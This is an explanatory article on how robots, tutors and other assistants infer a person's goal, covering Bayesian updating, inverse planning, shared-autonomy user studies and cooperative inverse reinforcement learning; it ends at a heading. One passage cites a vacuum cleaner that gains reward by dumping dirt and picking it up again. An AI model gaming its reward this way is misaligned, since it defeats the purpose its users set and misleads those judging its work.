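# Models of human goals in robots, tutors and other AI assistants

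## What it means for a machine to infer a person's goal

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to bring about from what the person does or says. Engineers want machines to do this because many machines that help people work towards an outcome that often nobody has specified exactly. These machines include robot arms, tutoring programs, household robots and characters in games. Here, an assistant is any such machine, and the goal is the outcome the person wants. The subject draws on robotics, machine learning and cognitive science, the field that builds computational models of thought.

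A person steering a robot arm with a joystick towards two cups on a table may want either the left cup or the right one. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, explain that the joystick is noisy and often controls fewer directions of movement than the arm has, which makes steering tedious and puts some grasps out of reach. Software can help by lining up the gripper, but only for a particular cup, and lining it up with the left cup hinders a person who wants the right one. The amount of help needed also depends on the goal. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, give the example of a user who may want a large water glass or a small pill bottle. The bottle calls for more assistance in the last few centimetres, where precision matters.

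One pupil simplifies 1 + 3x to 4x, and another simplifies 1 + 5.9x + 3.2x to 1 + 8.1x. In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths classify these errors differently. The first comes from a "mal-rule", a faulty rule of algebra that lets the pupil add a plain number to a multiple of x. The second pupil was right to collect the terms in x but added them incorrectly. A lesson on which terms combine wouldn't help the second pupil, and a reminder to check the arithmetic wouldn't help the first. It also matters whether a pupil wants the answer or wants to be able to find it alone, because a program that fills in the correct line would defeat the second aim.

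In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The assistant never sees the plan of the house and must infer it from the player's actions. When the player outlines a foundation, the assistant digs it out. When the assistant builds the walls too high and the player breaks one block, it removes the others at that height. The assistant needs to know very little of the plan to dig a foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

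### States, rewards and the part the machine cannot see

Researchers describe all of these cases in one vocabulary. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as where the gripper and the cups are. An *action* is, for example, a push of the joystick or a movement of the arm. A *reward function* scores each state or action by how well it serves the goal, and a *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. The states, actions and reward function, together with a rule for how actions change the state, make up a Markov decision process. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates this with golf. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. Each shot has a reward of −1, so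 a good policy finishes the course in as few shots as possible.

The assistant at the table with two cups doesn't know which cup counts as success. A hidden parameter θ represents this missing fact. It determines the reward function and has two possible values here, left cup and right cup. A problem of acting step by step when part of the state is hidden is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the standard account of POMDPs in artificial intelligence. The machine receives observations that bear on the hidden part of the state and keeps a *belief*, a probability for each value the hidden part might have. Its policy maps beliefs to actions.

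Javdani and colleagues model the robot arm's task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and assume that the user's goal stays the same throughout. The system knows the arm's position but not the goal, which it infers from the user's joystick inputs. The same kind of model applies to assistants in general. Laidlaw and colleagues cite earlier work showing that once a designer has fixed a rule for how a person behaves, finding the best assistant for that person means solving a POMDP. Solving one exactly is usually impractical, so working systems approximate the solution.

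Estimating how likely each goal is works better than guessing one when the machine is unsure. A robot arm might be helping a user reach one of two cups that are equally likely to be the goal. If the gripper is well back from the table, moving forward brings it closer to both cups, so the arm can help before it knows which one the user wants. If the gripper is directly between the cups, no movement brings it closer to both, so the arm should let the user steer until it has more evidence.

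### Two cups, one joystick

The belief has to change as the person acts, and Bayes' rule says how:

$$P(\theta \mid a, s) \propto P(a \mid s, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

In words, the new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a person with that goal would have done what this person just did. That chance comes from the *human model*, the assistant's assumption about how a person with a given goal acts. If the model has people always taking the best action, one twitch of the joystick rules out a cup for good. If it has them acting at random, the assistant never learns anything. The usual choice lies in between. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

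$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a'))}$$

Here Q is the value of the action to someone with goal θ: the reward to expect from taking it and carrying on sensibly afterwards. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. (Papers that count costs instead of values put a minus sign in the exponent.)

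Suppose the user can push left or right, β is 2, and a push towards the wanted cup is worth 1 more than a push away from it. A user who wants the left cup then pushes left with probability e²/(e² + 1), which is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. A user who wants the right cup pushes left with probability 0.12. The assistant starts with an even belief and sees one push to the left:

$$P(\text{left cup}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

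A second push to the left raises the probability that the user wants the left cup to 0.98. Each push to the left multiplies the odds on the left cup by e², about 7.4, so they go from even to 7.4 to 1 and then to about 55 to 1. A push to the right divides them by the same factor. The result also depends on the starting belief. If this user has wanted the left cup only one time in ten, one push to the left raises its probability to only 0.45, and a second raises it to 0.86.

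Now suppose the user also pushes straight ahead, which is equally good for reaching either cup. The push is equally likely under both goals, so its probability cancels in Bayes' rule and the assistant's belief doesn't change, no matter how many such pushes the user makes. An action is informative only to the extent that it is better for one goal than for another, so a perfectly efficient user may give the assistant no evidence about the goal until late in the movement.

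The value of β is itself a guess about the person. At β = 0.5, the same two pushes to the left raise the belief only to 0.73, so an assistant that assumes β = 2 for a user with a bad tremor will assign much too high a probability to its guess about the goal. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on learning tasks from a few demonstrations, partly addresses this by using two βs. One governs how well people choose a plan and the other how cleanly they carry it out, so the model can represent someone who picks a sensible route but follows it shakily.

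Current robot software uses similar arithmetic. In the system of Farhadi and colleagues, the probability of a joystick input falls exponentially as a weighted sum of two errors grows. The angle between the push and the straight line to the goal has a weight of 0.7, and the error in the strength of the push has a weight of 0.3. The system starts with all goals equally likely and updates their probabilities at every step. Because the evidence builds up gradually, an assistant's estimate of the goal tends to be most reliable near the end of the task, when there is little left to help with.

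### Inverse planning: how people read one another

Baker and colleagues proposed this kind of calculation as a theory of how people infer each other's goals. When we plan, we work from a goal to the actions that reach it. They argued that when we watch somebody else, we work backwards from the actions to the goal that would explain them, and they called this *inverse planning*. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may move erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand. They built a model for each explanation. The first assumes a single fixed goal plus noise, the second lets goals change, and the third allows a stop on the way to the goal. They compared these models with a crude rule that involves no planning and takes the goal to be whatever the walker last moved towards.

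In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three marked goals, A, B and C. The experimenters told them that the dots were aliens, paused the film at various points and asked them to rate how likely each goal was. As long as the dot was on a shortest path to both A and B, people rated the two about equally. They also took account of routes the dot had passed up, rating B less likely if the dot went round the middle wall when a gap in it led straight to B. In a second experiment, a new group of 16 saw the whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. The table gives the correlation of each model's predictions with people's ratings, at the model's best settings.

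| Assumption about the goal | Judged during the movement | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Can change | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| May include a stop on the way | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The 0.98 (reached with β = 2) calls for caution because the crude last-move rule gets 0.97, and on most paths any sensible method gives the same answer. Better evidence comes from a handful of trials in which the dot's latest steps suited A and B equally but its earlier route had favoured A. In those trials, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, a result that the planning models reproduced and the last-move rule could not. So people seem to add up evidence over the whole path, at least for dots in mazes.

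The best way to reach a landmark depends on a person's body, and is different for someone in a wheelchair, but dots have no bodies. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, extended inverse planning to a simulated figure with two hands, handling blocks that can fall. Plans are again Boltzmann-distributed, so those whose movements take less kinetic energy are more likely. In one trial, the plan that takes the least energy is to pull out a red block so that the blocks resting on it drop into place, and a planner that leaves out gravity cannot find it. Across several experiments, including one in which 60 people judged the goals and actions of someone building with blocks, this model came closer to human judgments than a standard robot planner, simple rules of thumb and ChatGPT 5.0, which newer models have since overtaken. Shah and colleagues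 conclude that robots meant to work with people should have models of this sort. That may well be right, but the experiments measured agreement with human observers and did not involve a robot helping anyone.

### Inverse reinforcement learning: the engineer's version

Engineers have also studied this inverse problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the task of extracting a reward function, or scoring rule, from behaviour that is optimal for it. The people watching the maze had only three letters to choose from, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for the whole reward function. A machine could then use that function to learn the skill itself.

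Ng and Russell began by describing the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The same behaviour fits many reward functions. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function, but produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by that function. That is enough for a machine that will take over a task. An assistant has a harder problem, because it mostly has to do something other than what the person is doing. Laidlaw and colleagues make this point about autocomplete tools, which predict the user's next move when they should complement it.

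Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) overlap so much that Baker and colleagues use both names for their own method. Papers that distinguish the two, such as *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), do so because inverse planning also models the thinking behind an action, for instance what the person noticed, while IRL models only the reward.

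### Behaviour, goal and belief

An assistant can therefore model different things about a person. Suppose the person at the table reaches for the left cup because they think it holds coffee, but it is empty and the coffee is in the right one. A model of *behaviour* predicts that the hand will go left. A model of the *goal* represents the person as wanting coffee, and a model of *belief* represents them as thinking the coffee is on the left. An assistant that models only behaviour will help the hand reach the empty cup faster. One that infers goals but assumes the person knows what is in each cup will conclude that they wanted an empty cup. To offer the coffee, the assistant has to infer both the goal and the mistaken belief.

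*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) sorts the methods by their output: imitation learning gives a policy for how to behave, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gives a reward function, and goal recognition gives a label or a probability for each candidate goal. Behaviour is the easiest to learn, because a machine can copy it from recordings without a model of the reasons behind it. Learned behaviour can also include habits that a model of efficient walkers misses, such as always walking to the grocer's through the park. But it does worse when the surroundings change. If a wall blocks the usual path, the recording is of little use, while someone who knows the destination can still predict the way round.

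Inferring beliefs as well as goals is harder. Baker and colleagues avoided this in their mazes by assuming that the dot could see everything. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the probability of an action depends on the person's goal and the state they believe the world is in, and Bayes' rule gives a joint probability for the two. The person's own decision problem is now a POMDP, because part of the world is hidden from them, and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) models the observed person's behaviour this way. A single action then becomes ambiguous, since a person who reaches left may want the left cup or may be wrong about what is in it.

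A tutor can be nearly certain that an algebra pupil's immediate aim is to solve for x, but doesn't know what the pupil believes a legal step does to an equation. In *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, Rafferty and Griffiths (2014) inferred pupils' algebra skills from their written steps, without restricting how pupils could transform an equation.

### One person, one machine, and where researchers part

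Researchers in cooperative AI treat this problem as part of a larger subject. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the relation between a person and their machine "vertical" coordination. The person's wishes have priority, and if the machine's preferences match them, the two have purely common interests. They can still fail to coordinate. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher would happily work on either of two problems as long as a colleague joins in, but doesn't know which one the colleague prefers and picks the wrong one, so both lose out. The paper's main concern, however, is "horizontal" coordination among several parties whose wishes all count. Funding has had a similar focus. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) is for work on the risks of large populations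 of AI agents deployed by many different actors.

People who build assistants disagree about how much goal inference a helper needs. Some have the machine infer the goal, keep track of its uncertainty and plan its help accordingly. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person is also a player and may act in ways meant to teach the machine. Others train the machine with many different partners and expect what it learns to carry over to strangers. A third group has the machine widen the person's options without inferring the goal, so that whatever the person wants is easier to reach. Still others prefer a machine that takes instructions and asks when they are unclear, since people can usually talk. The dispute is about whether anyone can infer goals from behaviour that habit, error and false belief have also shaped, whether a machine that is unsure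 of the goal will stay open to correction, and what help means when the person wants to learn to manage without it.

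## Inferring the goal while helping: shared control and household assistants

Different goals often require the same first steps. To pick up any of three bites on a plate, a fork has to point downwards, and someone making either a salad or a stew needs the vegetables out of the cupboard. An assistant that weighs all the likely goals can take those steps straight away, like the gripper that moves forward towards both cups, while one that must know the goal first has to wait, often through the part of the job where help would save the most effort. This is the strongest argument for building helpers around goal inference, and researchers have tested it on robot arms, file browsers and simulated kitchens.

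### The person as part of the environment

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes the general problem as a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. The person picks a goal from a finite list, such as the dishes they might cook or the folders they might open. The person and the assistant then take turns acting until one of them reaches the goal. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but never the goal. It shares the person's rewards and can choose to do nothing on its turn.

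This model represents the person as a fixed policy for each goal, which doesn't have to be a good one. Once the designer has specified these policies, the assistant can treat the person as part of the environment. If it opens a door, for example, the person walking through is part of what happens next. Each goal then defines an ordinary Markov decision process. The assistant doesn't know which of these processes it is in, so the whole problem is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden.

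Even though the hidden goal stays fixed, the problem is not much easier in the worst case than a general POMDP, where the hidden part can keep changing. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The assistant and the person take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false, the person at random, and the hidden goal is one clause that must come out true. The assistant is certain to succeed only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true whatever the person does, and deciding whether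 such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

The person in this puzzle reveals nothing about their goal until the last move, whereas real people mostly head for what they want. Fern and colleagues therefore studied a narrower class of problems, in which the assistant offers help with one particular action, such as opening a door or showing a shortcut to a folder. If the action suits the person's goal, they accept and the assistant scores a point. Otherwise, they ignore the offer and lose nothing. Finding the best policy can still be PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule does well. The assistant discards every goal that the person's actions have ruled out, then offers the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their starting probabilities.

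With this rule, each refused offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals holding at least half of that probability, the refusal rules those goals out. If it suited less than half, so did the action the person took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable action. The person's action then rules out more than half. The assistant therefore makes at most log₂(1/P(θ)) wrong offers when the person's goal has starting probability P(θ). That limit is ten for 1,024 equally likely folders and two for a folder that the user opens a quarter of the time. No assistant can do much better in general, since Fern and colleagues also describe a case with N goals in which every assistant averages at least ½ log₂ N mistakes, or five for 1,024 goals.

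The guarantee assumes that wrong offers are harmless, which is true of an unwanted shortcut but not of a robot arm that moves towards the wrong cup. For such cases, Fern and colleagues update the belief by Bayes' rule and choose an action by estimating its value only a short way ahead. Searching further ahead improved results only slightly and took much more computation. The assistant initially assumes that a new user is close to rational, then learns their habits. In tests with people playing two simple computer games, the assistants substantially reduced the players' work. In a third test, on finding folders in a desktop file system, the method compared well with a program that other researchers had written specifically for that task. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper, purpose-built programs could handle all of these tasks, so the results are stronger evidence that the method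 is general than that it is needed.

### Acting on one guess or on all of them

*Shared autonomy* means controlling a device by combining the user's input with the machine's assistance. Engineers have applied it to surgical tools and to robot arms and wheelchairs for disabled people. Most of these systems *predict, then act*. They estimate the user's goal and start to help once their confidence in it is high enough. In a common version called blending, the device carries out a mixture of the user's command and the machine's, and the machine's share grows with its confidence.

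The robot arm of Javdani and colleagues doesn't wait for a confident prediction. For each goal, it works out the total cost still to come if the arm makes a certain movement now and then does whatever is best for that goal. It averages these costs, weighted by its belief, and picks the movement with the lowest average:

$$C(b,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, C_\theta(s,a)$$

Here b(θ) is the probability of goal θ, and C_θ is the cost if θ is the true goal. The method is called *hindsight optimisation* because it assumes that the true goal will become known immediately after this movement. That is too optimistic, so the estimate can be lower than the true cost but never higher, but the sum is quick enough to repeat 50 times a second.

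Suppose that going forward costs 4 whichever of two cups the user wants. Going left costs 3.5 if the user wants the left cup and 6 if not. When the probability of the left cup is p, the expected cost of going left is

$$3.5p + 6(1-p) = 6 - 2.5p$$

which is less than 4 only when p is above 0.8. At even odds, going left costs 4.75 on average, so the arm goes forward. In the earlier example of a fairly reliable user (β = 2), one push to the left raised the belief to 0.88. Going left now costs 3.8, and the arm turns. For a user with a tremor (β = 0.5), two pushes raise the belief only to 0.73, and the arm keeps going forward until a third push takes it to 0.82. A predict-then-act system with its threshold at 0.8 would turn at the same moments, but until then it would leave all the steering to the user.

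Averaging in this way ignores the value of learning the goal. If going right has the mirror-image costs, an arm that knew the goal at the start would incur a cost of 3.5 instead of 4, so a reliable answer to "which cup?" is worth up to 0.5. Hindsight optimisation assumes that the goal is about to be revealed anyway, so the arm never acts just to learn it. Javdani and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a user holding a joystick supplies evidence all the time, and that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

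The arm also has to avoid treating its own movements as evidence of the user's goal. If it drifts towards the left cup because it has inferred that the user wants that one, and then counts the drift as evidence, its confidence will keep growing without any new information from the user. Javdani and colleagues prevent this by updating the belief only on the user's joystick inputs.

### Speed, effort and the feeling of control

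In their first user study, Javdani and colleagues recruited ten people with experience in robotics. Each person used two joysticks to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with hindsight optimisation and once each with blending. They were faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation, and they noticed the gain in speed. But they gave blending a higher average rating, 4.9 against 4.1, on a seven-point scale of whether they would like to use each system. On a second scale, from 1 for preferring blending to 7 for preferring hindsight optimisation, they averaged 2.9. Neither difference in preference was statistically significant, but people felt significantly more in control with blending, and one remarked that hindsight optimisation seemed to have a mind of its own.

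Some users who liked hindsight optimisation had changed how they steered, giving the arm only enough input to indicate the right object and letting it do most of the moving. Users who preferred blending often steered against the arm's movement, which suggests it was approaching the object in a way they wouldn't have chosen.

The preference reversed in a harder task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) asked 23 able-bodied people to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm. The joystick controls only two of the arm's six kinds of movement at a time, so users must keep switching between three modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: unaided steering, blending, hindsight optimisation, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite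 itself.

Lining up the fork took 18.5 seconds on average with hindsight optimisation. Blending gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, because its prediction of which bite the user wanted was still too uncertain. By then, users had already turned the fork to point downwards, which was the most tedious part. Blending reduced joystick movement but did no better than unaided steering on success rate, time or mode switches. Hindsight optimisation beat both on all four measures, and eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes with it. Users also liked it more than blending and ranked it higher.

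The comparison is somewhat unfair to blending. This version measured confidence by how close the fork was to the nearest target, so it offered no help from far away, however clearly the user was steering toward one target. A better measure of confidence might have narrowed the gap but could not have closed it, because the system cannot be confident about one bite while the user is still turning the fork in a way that suits all three.

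Hindsight optimisation was slower in a third experiment, in which 28 people wrapped gifts with a two-armed robot called HERB. The person tied ribbons round four boxes and the robot stamped them, so the robot had to predict which box the person would go to next and choose another. With hindsight optimisation, the robot's hand never came within 8 centimetres of the person's. With a predict-then-act method, in which the robot acted on a prediction once it reached 50% confidence, the hands were that close 0.44% of the time. But the job took 65.9 seconds with hindsight optimisation, 60.6 with predict-then-act, and 58.6 when the robot ignored the person and stamped the boxes in a fixed order. The constant replanning slowed the robot's arm, and the other two methods also used a better motion planner. People's ratings depended on whether they had seen a near-collision, not on the method.

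People may dislike losing control even when they finish sooner, which remains a serious objection despite these results. In the feeding study, people felt less in control the more the robot did, and this held for every pair of methods. Full autonomy was the fastest of the four methods, and unaided steering and blending were the slowest, yet people tended to prefer unaided steering. One participant complained that the autonomous robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted", and another said that it made them feel inadequate. Most people who saw an autonomous attempt fail blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame it for failures when they shared control with the robot.

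The balance could be different for people who depend on a robot arm every day, but there is little evidence. Javdani and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm and preferred to have more control. But the more autonomous mode saved no time, so the study doesn't show that disabled users would turn down a faster arm. In 2016 interviews by Herlant and colleagues, people who owned assistive arms generally didn't try to eat with them because steering took too much effort, which suggests that full control is of little use to them for that task.

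The designers suggest that users might come to like the system with practice or an explanation, and one participant did say that their dislike had faded as they learned how it behaved. They also propose fitting the assistance to each user, and reducing it when a user seems to be making fine adjustments. Reducing it then would fix a fault in the feeding system, where the arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place when the camera had misjudged the position of a bite. Another proposal is to change the cost function so that the arm avoids whatever annoys people. This may be difficult, because the cost function in the first study already penalised movements that departed from the user's command, and people still felt less in control.

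The most convincing reply is that people are more willing to give up control when doing so saves them more effort. Picking up a cup by hand is easy, but cycling through joystick modes to turn a fork is tedious. This fits both studies, although they also differed in their tasks, participants and robot arms.

### A helper in a simulated home

A household has many more possible goals than a plate with three bites of food. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper for simulated apartments where a person sets the table, loads the dishwasher, stocks the fridge, prepares a meal or fetches snacks. Each goal specifies which objects go where and how many of each, for a total of 661 possible goals. The helper isn't told the person's goal, or even the type of task.

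Planning for every goal at every step would take too long, so the helper considers only 20 at a time. A neural network proposes these goals based on how the apartment has changed since the start, and a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps for each one. The helper then does inverse planning by discarding a goal and its plan when the person does something that isn't in the plan. When no goals are left, or the 15 steps are up, the network proposes 20 more. This is a form of *particle filter*, which represents a belief by a limited set of guesses, called particles, and revises the set as evidence comes in.

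The helper then looks for a useful sub-goal, such as getting a plate onto the table. It estimates the probability that the person needs this from the share of the 20 guesses that include it, multiplies that by the number of steps it would save the person, and subtracts its own effort and a penalty for disturbing the home. Suppose fetching a plate would take the helper 10 steps and save the person 20. If 16 of the 20 guesses include the plate, the sub-goal is worth 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 before the penalty. If only 8 do, it is worth 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2, and the helper doesn't fetch the plate.

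In one run, the person was setting the kitchen table for three. At step 2, the person walked towards the dishwasher, and the helper dropped its guesses about apples and salmon, which were elsewhere. When the person picked up a fork at step 8, the helper went to get a plate. Only at step 10, when the person headed for the kitchen table, could the helper tell which table to use. When the table is still in doubt, the helper hands the plates to the person. Like moving the gripper forward, this helps whichever table the person has in mind. The helper also puts back things that turn out not to be needed.

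Over 100 test episodes in apartments that the network hadn't seen in training, a helper that knew the true goal sped up the work by 129%. NOPA helped less than that, but more than every other method that didn't know the goal. One of these methods acted only on the single most probable goal, and NOPA's lead over it grew when the network had 300 training episodes instead of 6,000, so keeping several guesses mattered most when the guesses were poor. Another method chose whatever was useful for the widest range of goals, without watching the person, and helped little.

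Puig and colleagues also had ten people control the character in the apartment, over 40 trials. NOPA again outperformed a helper that followed its best guess and one that followed a random guess. The experimenters assigned the people's goals, which all came from the same five types of task, and the helper could see every object in the home.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

A person at a kitchen counter might want to open the oven, wipe a plate or pour coffee, and no designer can list every possible goal. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a large language model to list these goals and update the list as the work goes on. The model receives a description of the scene and of what the user has done so far, and proposes goals that each consist of an action and an object. Once the oven is open, for example, it might add the goal of putting food in.

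The system samples many proposals from the model at once and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops sampling when no more than one proposal in 20 is a one-off, because frequent one-offs suggest that other plausible goals have yet to appear. The goals proposed most often start with the highest weights. The system then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the user moves the joystick. The more closely a push matches the movement that would serve a goal, the more weight that goal gains. If the push runs against every goal on the list, the system infers that it has missed the right goal or is helping in the wrong way, and it leaves the user in full control.

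When one goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot starts to help with that goal, using short programs that the language model has written. The robot's commands make up only a tenth of the blend, so the user can always override them. Fu and colleagues use a belief over many goals to decide when to help, but the robot then helps with only one goal. This is closer to predict-then-act than to hindsight optimisation, and it means the robot doesn't look for actions that would serve several goals at once.

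Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks that it had not been told about, and compared it with unaided steering and two other recent systems, SAPS and CASPER. With SAPS, the user stated the goal in words, and the system blended the user's steering with a pretrained robot policy. CASPER, like the new system, inferred the goal with a foundation model, but it took full control once it had chosen one. In scenes for which the robots had prepared skills, the new system succeeded more often and finished sooner than both. In an unfamiliar scene, SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time, while the new system reached 100% by the third attempt, after learning from the user's steering. Users had three attempts only with the new system, so their practice may account for some of that rise.

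Eleven of the twelve preferred the new system, and the other preferred to steer unaided. They said that SAPS often resisted their inputs and that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses. This supports the idea that people accept help more readily when they can easily overrule it. The new system reduced effort, since users spent less of the time on the joystick, but success rates and total times were similar to those of unaided steering.

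### Steering people towards a revealing choice

All of these assistants wait for the person to give something away. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have the robot bring that moment forward. They look for *critical decision points*, states in which people with different goals would do different things next. To find them, they add up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

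$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Each π is the policy of a person with one of the goals, and D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. In the two-cup example, a user with β = 2 pushes left with probability 0.88 if they want the left cup and 0.12 if they want the right one, a difference of 0.76. Where users with either goal would push straight ahead, the difference is zero. A push reveals most when the arm is directly between the cups, but that is also where the arm can help least before the push, so a robot has to balance gaining information against making progress.

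In a cooking task with 30 recipes, the robot makes this trade-off by looking up to four moves ahead. It favours actions that fit many recipes and lead the person to make an informative choice. If the meal could be a salad or a stew, the robot finishes gathering the ingredients but puts none of them in the bowl or the pan. The person then has to decide where the kale goes, which shows the robot which meal they are making. Because the robot does the jobs that many recipes share, the person is left mainly with recipe-specific ones.

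Ghose and colleagues compared this method with three others. One sought whatever information it could get soonest, one looked for decision points but ignored what had happened so far, and one, Bayesian Delegation, updated its belief and acted on the most likely goal. The table gives the number of unnecessary steps that the person and robot took together. A simulated meal needed 18.7 steps on average.

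| Method | Simulation, 30 recipes | Real robot, smoothie | Real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Seeking information at once | 7.0 | 7 | 8 |
| Decision points without history | 9.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The method also works against an opponent. In a game of hide-and-seek, the seeking robot shows itself so that the hider flees towards a junction, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider turns. In tests with real robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 steps longer, and chasing the hider on sight took 24 steps longer.

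The large gap in the cooking results shows how much worse a passive observer can do when many goals begin with the same steps. But the simulated cooks followed valid recipes from the same set the robot had learned from, and on the real robots one of the researchers played the human, so the experiments didn't test whether ordinary users would object to the arrangement. A cook who would rather fetch the ingredients and leave the chopping to the robot might well resent it, and Javdani and colleagues avoided information-seeking moves because they feared that kind of annoyance.

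## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the person as a player who teaches

A cook who knows that the robot is trying to guess the recipe can help, for instance by putting the kale straight into the salad bowl. The methods described so far don't allow for this. The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues treats the person as part of the environment, with a fixed way of acting for each goal, so the modelled person has no reason to make the goal obvious. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the person may give up a little reward now to get better help later.

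### What plain IRL gets wrong about coffee

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were worried about machines that pursue the wrong objective. One of their examples is a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. They found two faults in a possible remedy, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the robot would watch people, infer their reward function and act on it.

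If a robot watches someone head for the coffee machine every morning and adopts the reward function it infers, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, and having it use what it observes only to improve its estimate of that reward. The robot then brings the person coffee.

The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the observed behaviour is an efficient way of doing the task. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. Someone who wanted the robot to take over would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. They would also let it try, even if its first attempts were bad, and the robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol. Standard IRL can't represent any of this, because the robot only watches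 and the person acts as if alone.

### The parts of the game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a small kitchen as an example. On each turn, the person and the robot can each prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomato, or do nothing. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and cannot tell the robot which.

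| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | The actions open to the person and to the robot | Prepare one unit of something, or nothing |
| $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The amounts go up by whatever the two prepare |
| $\Theta$ | The possible goals, one of which is the true θ | Sandwich or soup |
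| $R$ | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| $P_0$ | The probabilities of the starting states and goals | An empty counter and a probability for each meal |
| $\gamma$ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | A late dinner is worth less than an early one |

The game begins with a draw from $P_0$. Both players know this distribution, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, collect the same reward and see what the other did. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. No part of that reward is for teaching or learning as such, but a better-informed robot earns more for both players, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

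Researchers now often call this an *assistance game*, and it is the framework behind the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues. It makes the strong assumption that the person knows θ from the start. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out that people may still be learning what they want. In their version, the person doesn't know the reward function either and learns it from the rewards they receive, as a diner learns which dishes they like at a new restaurant.

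### Why the robot only has to remember its belief

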